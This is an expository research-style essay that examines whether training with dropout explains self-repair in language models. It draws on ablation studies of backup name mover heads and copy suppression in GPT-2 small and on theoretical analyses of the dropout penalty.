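# Dropout and Co-adaptation as an Explanation for Self-repair in Language Models

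## Ablation and self-repair in language models

Self-repair is the tendency of a language model to compensate for the loss of one of its own parts. Researchers often switch off a part during a computation to learn what it does, and they often find that later parts change their output and restore some of what was lost. One early explanation is dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at every step. A network trained with values missing might cope better when a researcher removes a part.

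### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text, then converts the logits into probabilities. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Researchers therefore subtract the average logit from each one or measure the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens.

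A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce logits. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has twelve layers. Each layer contains attention heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small), which move information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on one position at a time. An MLP layer consists of neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small). Each neuron activates on certain patterns in its input and adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activation.

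All these parts add their output to the residual stream, a running total stored as a long list of numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream at any depth as the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all previous layers. It also showed that the heads within a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. A component is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron. After the last layer, the model rescales the total to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

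As long as one holds the rescaling factor fixed, everything after the last layer is linear, and so the logit of a token splits into one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the full decomposition. In short form it is

logit of token t = w · C₁ + w · C₂ + … + w · Cₙ + b

where C₁ to Cₙ are the outputs of the components at the last position, w is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of t, and b is a constant. The additive structure also makes self-repair possible. A later component takes the running total as its input, so when an earlier output disappears from the total, the later component computes something different.

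### Three ways to ablate a component

The decomposition gives each component's own contribution to the logit, but not the effect that contribution has through later components. To include this effect, researchers ablate the component. They run the model on a prompt, replace the component's output, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the logits with those of the intact model. They can replace the output in several ways, which give different results.

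Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the easiest method to implement, but there is no reason to think that zero is a neutral value for a component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later parts of the network may have come to rely on a component's average output as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy. It is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for the main experiments and then repeats them with mean ablation as a check. Zero ablation is also connected to dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that an all-zero output typically falls outside anything that occurred in a network's training, unless whole layers were randomly switched off during training.

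Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the model needs.

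Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component produces on a different prompt. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled option because every replacement is a value the component really takes. The results are noisy, varying a good deal with the prompt that supplies the replacement, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the effects of replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each measurement. Mean ablation instead averages the outputs first and runs the model once with that average.

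Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, object that none of these methods lets the experimenter control how much of a signal the ablation removes. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false and otherwise identical, and with individual neurons that carry much of the model's true-or-false verdict. On their scale the strength of an intervention is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

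where v is the value the experimenter inserts, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the present one. The intact model sits at λ = 1. At λ = 0 the signal is gone, and at λ = −1 the neuron signals the opposite verdict at full strength.

Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2. Zero ablation here removes the signal for "true" and also injects a signal for "false" at twice its natural strength. If the two activations are 3 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −5. Mean ablation is near neutral on average, but not for each pair. The evidence on how models respond to such interventions comes mostly from one task, but the arithmetic applies to any activation that differs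 between two prompts. This is a reason for caution when comparing amounts of repair measured with different kinds of ablation.

### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

McGrath and colleagues describe the effects of an ablation with two terms from causal inference. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a token's logit with every other component held fixed, which is its term w · C in the decomposition above. Its total effect is the change in the logit when one ablates the component and lets all later components respond. If no later component responds and the replacement adds nothing to the logit itself, the logit falls by exactly the direct effect.

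Self-repair is the departure from that simple case. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total effect, the logit after the ablation minus the logit before it, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation and track the logit of the token that comes next in the text. McGrath and colleagues instead track the token that the intact model rates most likely. An output taken from an unrelated prompt adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit, so ΔDE is roughly the negative of the original direct effect.

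Rushing and Nanda give an example in which a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes that effect, so ΔDE is −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the extra amount that the rest of the model supplies after the ablation. A researcher who looked only at the drop in the logit would conclude that the head contributed only 0.2, less than half of its direct effect. This makes self-repair a problem for people who use ablation to work out which components matter for a task.

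If ablating the same head lowers the logit by the full 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0 and nothing has compensated. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6. This is over-repair, in which the model gives the right token a higher score without the head than with it. Over-repair does happen on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair for the same head varies widely from token to token, so any single figure for a head is an average of widely scattered values. If the logit falls by 0.8, the formula gives −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components relied on the head's output and do worse without it. Repair and breakage can presumably happen at once, in which case the formula gives only their net effect.

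The measure has two limits that affect the argument about dropout. First, it covers only direct effects. Many components mainly prepare information for later ones and add little to any logit themselves, so the formula cannot show whether anything has replaced their function. Second, it measures how much repair occurs but not how it happens. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups, components that do little until the usual component fails and then take over. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that repair occurs because a later component, which already opposed the signal in the intact model, opposes it less once the signal is gone. Either process could produce the 0.3 in the example. Dropout was first proposed to explain heads that seemed to take over.

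### Why self-repair calls for an explanation

McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers of the model they studied, ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would cause. They had expected it to do at least as much, and probably more, because ablation also deprives later components of an input they learned to use.

It is also unclear what a model gains from self-repair. A model in use always has all its parts, so robustness to their removal protects it against something that never happens, and McGrath and colleagues remark that it looks like a waste of parameters. Training adjusts a network only to predict text better, and a pure spare would not help with that. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, and add that redundancy is more likely to appear when one examines only a narrow part of a model's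 behaviour. A head that looks like a spare on one kind of sentence may affect predictions on others.

Dropout could explain self-repair because it removes parts of the network throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed this after they switched off the heads that normally supply "Mary" in GPT-2 small and found that the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%. They suggested that dropout had optimised the model for "robustness to dysfunctional parts", but did not test this. The suggestion is consistent with how GPT-2 was trained. According to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, its developers used a dropout rate of 0.1, so each affected value had a one-in-ten chance of becoming zero at any step. Most large language models are now trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model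 trained without it, and wrote that they had disproved the hypothesis.

One model that repairs itself despite being trained without dropout is enough to refute the hypothesis that dropout is necessary for self-repair. Dropout could still be sufficient to produce self-repair, or it could merely strengthen a tendency that arises anyway. Testing these two hypotheses requires models that differ only in dropout. A simple comparison of GPT-2 with Chinchilla won't do, because they also differ in size, training data and much else.

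## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The dropout explanation began as a guess about a surprising result. Wang and colleagues were tracing how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To check whether they had missed any heads that supply the answer, they ablated the ones they had found, and the model's performance barely dropped.

### The indirect object task

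Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the right answer. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, so the model has to name the other. They built the sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

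A simple procedure for the task is to list the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small that together do something close to this. An attention head gives each token up to the current one a weight, called its attention, and copies information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Some heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to turn the attention of the last group, the name mover heads, away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

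The three name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head from zero. Wang and colleagues found them by replacing each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measuring the direct effect on the logits while holding every other head's output fixed. Replacing any of the three sharply lowered the logit difference. The name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.59, and they copy names in general. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended wholly to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

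The same search found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit difference. They also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers. Although these heads had the largest positive direct effects of any in the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. When the researchers repeated their search with the name movers ablated, several heads that had previously added a little to the logit difference were now its main contributors. The two negative heads had also weakened, and 10.7 now increased the logit difference.

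From the heads that now pushed towards the right answer, Wang and colleagues picked eight and called them backup name mover heads. The name suggests a uniform set of spares, but the eight behaved quite differently from one another in the intact model:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resembled the name movers, both in where they attended and in what they wrote.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", and copied both.
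- 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and copied that, which favours the wrong answer.
- 9.7 attended to the second "John" and seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

The group is also loosely defined. Wang and colleagues kept heads whose effect passed a threshold of 2% and that did not already belong to another group, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Two members, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be backups in the strict sense. They sit in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before name mover 10.0. Heads within a layer do not receive each other's output, so nothing that happens to the name movers can change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. They can only be among several heads that each supply some of the answer all the time.

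Wang and colleagues hypothesised that dropout caused this compensation, but said more work was needed to find where the effect comes from and whether it occurs outside this one case. In their appendix, they are more cautious and call both the reason and the mechanism unclear. They looked briefly at only one other model, GPT-2 medium, which belongs to the same family.

### How much the backups supply

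In 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the compensation in the same heads in more detail. They used zero ablation on 96 sentences from a single template and repeated the measurements with four random draws of sentences. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. They also split the logit difference into the direct contributions of groups of heads, before and after the ablation.

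| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The columns do not add up exactly to the last row because the MLP layers and the original token vectors also contribute a little. The name movers' direct contribution was nearly as large as the entire logit difference, yet removing them lowered the difference by only 0.28. The contribution of the eight backup heads rose by 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, changing from net opposition to the right answer to net support for it. So about half of the compensation among the heads came from heads not classed as backups. The 133 include the two negative heads, but Gong and colleagues do not break the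 group down further.

The name movers and the backups compensate for each other, so ablating both groups together does more damage than the separate ablations would suggest. Removing the three name movers caused a loss of 0.28, and removing the eight backups with the name movers in place caused a loss of 0.30. Removing all eleven heads caused a loss of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the losses from ablating each head separately (0.67). For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum. Even with all eleven heads removed, the right name still had the higher logit in 71% of sentences, so other parts of the model can also do some of the task.

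A rise in the backups' contribution does not prove that they cause the repair, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while freezing the eight backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. Freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which raised the total loss from 0.28 to about 0.85. This further drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because later components compensated in turn. The test is also noisy, since freezing eight random heads lowered the logit difference by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

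Selection is a problem here too, because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads for what they did after the ablation, so it is not very surprising that their contribution grows. To address this, Gong and colleagues drew up a second list from the intact model alone, looking for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names but contribute little. They found five, three of which are on the original list. Freezing these five after removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.51, compared with 0.13 for comparable heads in the same layers. This is better evidence than the original list provides that heads with a small role in the intact model do part of the repair.

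Ordinary ablation easily misses such heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the damage from ablating each one in the intact model, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ranks each head by how much the effect of ablating it grows once the name movers are removed, and it raised that figure to 94%. Only four of its top eight heads were on Wang and colleagues' list, but freezing those eight did more damage than freezing the documented backups (0.90 against 0.57), so the original list evidently omits some heads that matter.

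The backup heads respond gradually as the name movers weaken. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose to about 4%, 8%, 11% and finally 15% above its level in the intact model. Over the full range, their direct contribution nearly tripled, so the heads seem mostly to have changed what they write rather than how much. For example, head 10.6 already gave the right name an attention of 0.29 in the intact model but contributed only 0.07 to the logit difference. Its contribution rose to 0.21 when the name movers were removed.

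### Why the loss is 11% in one study and 5% in the other

Gong and colleagues' figures amount to an 11% loss in logit difference, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same three heads in the same model. Part of the gap comes from the intact logit difference, which was 2.57 in the later study and 3.56 in the earlier one. Gong and colleagues' loss of 0.28 would be 8% of the larger figure. The intact values probably differ because Gong and colleagues used one template in which the right name always comes first, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates and both orders of the names.

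The studies also used different types of ablation. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation removed the identity of the name a head was copying but kept the signal that it was supplying one. Zero ablation removes both, so it can do more damage. However, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation can also shrink the residual stream more than other kinds do. The final normalisation then scales up what is left, which tends to hide damage. Neither study ran the other's set-up, so we cannot tell how much of the gap each difference explains. In both, about nine tenths of the logit difference remains.

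### The heads that write against the answer

The weakening of the negative heads can be explained without spare heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text as well as on the name task. They found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words it has already seen. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

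Three things have to happen for this copy suppression to take place:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to check the last two steps across the whole vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token makes the head attend to that token more strongly than to any other. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. They then deleted everything 10.7 does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

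This negative feedback accounts for part of the self-repair on the name task. In the intact model, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. When the name movers are removed, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker when it reaches 10.7, so the head suppresses it less. The logit of "Mary" loses the name movers' support, but it also loses much of the suppression, which offsets part of the drop.

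To find out how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues compared the contribution of each later component to the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers. The share of the repair that belongs to a component c is

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where x is a component's contribution in the intact model, y is its contribution after the ablation, and the sum runs over all components after the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. People sometimes attribute the whole figure to 10.7, but it belongs to the pair. It is also unclear exactly which heads the experiment ablated, since the text describes all three name movers and the caption of the plot mentions only those in layer 9. The figure does fit with Gong and colleagues' finding that about half of the compensation came from heads outside the backup group.

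Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He ablated heads of GPT-2 small in various combinations and fitted a formula to predict the effect of new combinations. The effects of separate groups of heads did not simply add up, so the formula needed terms for pairs of groups. Of the three pairs he tested, the term for name movers and negative name movers improved the predictions most.

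Wang and colleagues saw the contribution of head 10.7 turn positive. If the head had merely stopped opposing "Mary", its contribution would have risen only to zero. It may have begun to suppress "John", which also raises the logit difference, but nobody has shown this.

McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, and each reversal raises the logit of "Mary". The signal that makes the backup heads attend less is still unknown. In the 2023 preprint of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and looked at how later heads responded to the rest. This made little difference for most backup heads, so they must be responding to something else that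 the name movers write.

### Backup heads on ordinary text

The backup heads contribute even when nothing is ablated. Their direct contribution in the intact model is 0.57, and when Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on more general text, they observed instances of these heads moving names without any ablation. They don't report how often this happens, so the observation shows only that the heads have a use in the intact model.

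Rushing and Nanda also fed the backup heads, which are in later layers, the residual stream that the name movers read, in effect deleting everything the layers in between had written. The backup heads then began to move names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, and that on the name task the name movers act on it first and leave a signal that the name has already been moved.

A head that moves names in some sentences and is held back in others improves predictions in its own right, so training could produce it with or without dropout. Only a head that served purely as a spare would need something like dropout to explain it. The evidence from ordinary text therefore weakens the case that the backup heads need a special explanation, though it leaves open whether dropout made them more numerous or quicker to respond.

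### What one model can show about dropout

Self-repair in GPT-2 small is consistent with the dropout hypothesis. If the logit difference had collapsed, that would have been evidence that dropout is not sufficient to produce self-repair on this task. But this was a weak test of the hypothesis, because in 2022 nobody knew how often models trained without dropout also repair themselves. If they do so just as well, self-repair in GPT-2 small is not evidence for the hypothesis.

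More detailed studies of GPT-2 small have the same problem. The dropout hypothesis does not specify which heads should compensate or by how much, so the measurements by Gong and colleagues fit it no better than the original 5% did. Copy suppression offers another explanation for 39% of the repair, because head 10.7 reduces the model's errors on ordinary text and would be useful even if no part of the model ever failed. But that head also developed during training with dropout. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Pythia differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so this does not isolate what dropout contributed.

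## How dropout works and what co-adaptation means

Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental patterns in its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

### The algorithm

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, trained networks to recognise images, speech and documents. For each training example, they left out each hidden unit (a neuron between the input and the output) with probability one half. For testing, they used all the units and halved their outgoing weights, because twice as many units were active. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network was 160 test errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well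 reduced it to about 110.

Current software usually does the rescaling during training instead. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, note that the two versions are equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights. With a dropout rate of p, training works like this:

1. For each activation, make a random draw that drops it with probability p.
2. Set the dropped activations to zero and multiply the others by 1/(1 − p).
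3. Compute the prediction and its error, and adjust the weights of the thinned network that remains.
4. Make new draws for the next example.

After training, the network runs with every activation in place and no rescaling. At p = 0.1, an activation of 2 becomes 0 one time in ten and 2.22 the rest of the time. The average is still 2, so later layers receive the same input on average in training and in use. (Srivastava and colleagues write p for the probability of keeping a unit, so p and 1 − p change places in their formulas.)

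A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights, and dropout trains a randomly chosen one on each example. Running the full network after training roughly averages their predictions. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on MNIST by directly averaging the predictions of randomly thinned networks, and needed about 50 of them to match the full network.

### Units that are useful only together

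Hinton and colleagues wanted to prevent what they called complex co-adaptations, in which a unit "is only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors". Srivastava and colleagues explain that training adjusts each weight to reduce the error given what all the other units are doing, so a unit can end up correcting another unit's mistakes.

Suppose a network should output 1 and does so by adding the outputs of two units, 3 and −2. Without the second unit the output is 3, a squared error of 4, and without the first it is −2, a squared error of 9. With neither unit, the output is 0 and the squared error is 1, so having just one unit is worse than having none. Suppose instead that each unit outputs 0.5. The sum is still 1, but losing one unit leaves an output of 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. At a dropout rate of 0.1, exactly one of the two units is missing on 18% of training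 steps, so training will push the network away from the first arrangement.

Breaking up co-adaptation does not by itself create compensation. When one of the two 0.5 units is removed, the other still outputs 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues also expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things. They considered whether a network might become robust to dropout by making many copies of each unit, but called this "a poor solution" for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to get it through a noisy channel.

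Their evidence that dropout reduces co-adaptation is mostly visual. They trained two networks, each with 256 hidden units, to reproduce MNIST images, one with dropout and one without, and plotted what each unit responded to. Without dropout, hardly any unit seemed to detect anything meaningful alone. With dropout, the units picked out edges, strokes and spots, although both networks reproduced the images about equally well. The plots don't measure how much one unit's usefulness depends on another's. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) still describes the co-adaptation account as hypothetical.

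### The penalty on concentrated contributions

For a simple predictor, we can calculate exactly what dropout favours. Suppose the prediction is a sum, ŷ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the contribution of unit i (its activation times its weight), and the loss is the squared difference between ŷ and the target y. Dropout multiplies each contribution by a random factor r, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise.

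1. The average of r is (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 1, so the average prediction is still ŷ.
2. The average of r² is (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(1 − p). The variance of r is therefore 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p).
3. The draws are independent, so the variances add up. The variance of the prediction is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions.
4. The average squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance.

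This gives

expected loss = (y − ŷ)² + p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that depends on how the prediction is divided among the units. Srivastava and colleagues derive this penalty for linear regression, and Zhang and Xu (2022) prove in *Implicit regularization of dropout* that it also applies to a deep network if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer and the loss is squared error.

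At p = 0.1, the factor p/(1 − p) is 0.111. The penalties for different ways of reaching a target of 1 are as follows.

| How the units produce 1 | Sum of squared contributions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One unit contributes 1 | 1 | 0.111 |
| Two units contribute 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Ten units contribute 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| k units contribute 1/k each | 1/k | 0.111/k |
| Two units contribute 3 and −2 | 13 | 1.444 |

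The first row can be checked by hand. One time in ten the unit is dropped and the squared error is 1, which adds 0.1 to the average. The other nine times the output is 1.111 and the squared error is 0.012, which adds 0.011.

Equal shares always have the lowest penalty for a given total, so dropout favours spreading a prediction over many units. The co-adapted pair's penalty is 26 times that of the two equal units. Most of the gain from spreading comes from the first few added units, with a second unit lowering the penalty by 0.056 and an eleventh by only 0.001. The penalty also shrinks predictions. A single unit minimises the expected loss by contributing 0.9 instead of 1, which lowers the loss from 0.111 to 0.1.

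A unit that contributes nothing has no effect on the penalty. In this setting, dropout favours solutions in which every unit always supplies some of the answer, and it does not push the network to develop dormant backups.

### How far the result extends

The derivation assumes squared error and a prediction that is a plain sum, but a language model has neither. Some later work confirms the tendency to spread in more complex networks, and some finds quite different effects.

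The clearest support comes from Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, who studied networks with one hidden layer and no non-linearity. In these networks, the dropout penalty involves the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. They proved that this product is the same for all hidden units at every optimum. The weights of a linear network can be changed to equalize these products without changing the output, and so without reducing accuracy. They conclude that dropout leads to many units of limited influence instead of a few important ones. However, units with equal influence can still do different jobs.

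Zhang and Xu found that hidden neurons in non-linear networks tended to condense when trained with dropout. Their input weights lined up in a few groups, and the neurons in each group computed nearly the same thing. This keeps the penalty small when a network has neurons to spare, and it looks like the copying that Srivastava and colleagues considered a poor solution. But Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) report in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* that condensation also occurs without dropout in networks that start training with small weights. Mori and Mignacco (2025) solved the training of two-layer networks exactly in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* and found that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units. It is not obvious how to reconcile this with neurons becoming more alike, though the settings differ.

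Squared error is also the wrong loss for a language model, which outputs probabilities. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for logistic regression, which predicts the probability P of one of two outcomes. It is approximately

½ × p/(1 − p) × P(1 − P) × (sum of squared contributions)

The new factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. The pressure to spread is therefore about 25 times weaker for a confident prediction, although Wager and colleagues note that the approximation is too low there. This means dropout does not always discourage co-adaptation. In a footnote, they observe that it rewards rare features that are "positively co-adapted" with others if together they allow a confident prediction.

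Helmbold and Long (2016) found a more striking exception in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*. They gave deep networks a simple task, to output 1 when all the inputs are 1 and 0 when all the inputs are 0, and applied dropout at a rate of one half to both the inputs and the hidden units. A network could solve the task with only positive weights, by adding up its inputs. But they proved that if there are more than 18 inputs and the layers are wide enough, every network that minimises the dropout loss uses some negative weights.

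The proof relies on a block of hidden units with one unit per input. The first unit responds to the first input. The second responds to the second input, but negative weights hold it at zero as long as the first input is present. The third responds to the third input only if the first two are both missing, and so on. Unless dropout removes every input, exactly one unit in the block is active, so the later layers receive a steady signal.

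Helmbold and Long consider this arguably a form of co-adaptation, since the weights make sense only in combination. It is also a set of dormant backups, because the second unit does nothing until the first input fails and then takes over. This is the best theoretical reason I know of in this literature to think that dropout could produce backups and not just spread the load across units, because it shows a deep network gaining from them.

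 The proof does not show that ordinary training would find such a block, and GPT-2's dropout rate is far lower than one half.

The penalty may fade in large networks. Zhang and Xu trained networks of 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, either with dropout or with the penalty added to the loss by hand. Both versions reached over 88% accuracy on new images, against 79% for a network with neither. But they chose a small learning rate so that the formula would hold. Chizat and colleagues proved that as a two-layer network gets wider, the penalty survives only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion, which makes training impractically slow. At larger learning rates, dropout only updates a random subset of the neurons at each step. This fits the 0.111/k in the table above, since a prediction already spread over thousands of units leaves little to penalise. A transformer is a different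 kind of network, and a single attention head can carry a large share of a prediction, so the result raises doubt about the penalty in transformers but doesn't rule it out.

### Where dropout acts in GPT-2

GPT-2 largely follows the design of OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, which applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 in three places:

- **Embeddings:** the vectors for each token and its position, as they enter the residual stream.
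- **Attention weights:** the weights that each head gives to the current and earlier tokens.
- **Layer outputs:** what each attention layer and each MLP layer is about to add to the residual stream.

In GPT-2 small the residual stream holds 768 numbers at each token position, so dropout sets about 77 entries of each layer's output to zero. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its twelve heads before dropout, so all twelve lose the same entries. Unlike structured dropout, this kind never removes a whole head or layer. It also doesn't switch off individual MLP neurons, because it acts on the MLP layer's output after the neurons' contributions have been added together.

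Dropout on the attention weights comes closest to ablating a head. A head that attends mostly to one token loses most of what it copies whenever dropout removes the weight on that token. A name mover would have lost its attention weight on the right name on about one training step in ten. Dropout is sampled separately for each head, so all three name movers would have lost theirs simultaneously about once in a thousand steps.

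### Which language models used dropout

Liu and colleagues list the dropout rates of several well-known models. Chinchilla and Pythia used no dropout, and the released configuration of GPT-Neo sets its dropout rates to zero.

| Model | Developer | Dropout rate in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 0.1 |
| T5 | Google | 0.1 |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 0 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 0 |
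| Pythia | EleutherAI | 0 |
| LLaMA | Meta | None reported |

The entry for LLaMA is less certain than the three above it because the LLaMA paper does not mention dropout. The model was probably trained without it, but the developers may have used it and thought it too unimportant to report.

Developers stopped using dropout because overfitting, the problem it solves, had mostly gone away. Overfitting requires a network to see the same examples many times. Hinton and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 3,000 passes through the data, whereas developers now usually pretrain large language models on a single pass through an enormous collection of text, which gives the model little opportunity to memorise quirks of particular examples.

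Srivastava and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2014. They trained the same network on sets of 100 to 50,000 MNIST images. Dropout did not help on the smallest sets, helped more as the sets grew, and then helped less once there was enough data that overfitting was a minor problem. On more than 200,000 news articles, it lowered the error rate from 31.05% to 29.62%, a much smaller gain than on images and speech.

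Dropout also has drawbacks that are hard to justify without a gain in accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues found that it made training take two to three times as long, because each step adjusts a different thinned network and the updates are noisy. It also leaves part of the network unused at every step, so they advised making layers larger to compensate. Liu and colleagues found that language models pretrained with a single pass over the data did better without dropout.

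## The argument from dropout to self-repair

Wang and colleagues gave the dropout hypothesis only two sentences, but other researchers found it natural. In a forum discussion of *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, one commenter agreed that backup heads should intuitively come from dropout, and another would not have expected any in GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI trained without it. None of them spelled out how dropout leads to self-repair. A reconstruction of the argument needs four premises:

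1. Dropout penalises a network for relying on a single unit.
2. The network therefore spreads each of its functions over several components.
3. When one of those components is missing, the others do more.
4. The noise that dropout adds in training resembles ablation, so what the network learned from the noise also helps it after an ablation.

In a simple predictor, dropout penalizes concentrated contributions, which establishes the first premise. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the penalty is 0.111 when one unit makes the whole contribution and 0.056 when two units share it. The other premises are less secure, and the third is the weakest.

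### What GPT-2 has to spread

The penalty applies to whatever dropout acts on, which for GPT-2's layer outputs is the sum over all the heads or neurons in a layer. The penalty is therefore the same whether one head supplies the whole push towards "Mary" or twelve heads in the same layer each supply a twelfth.

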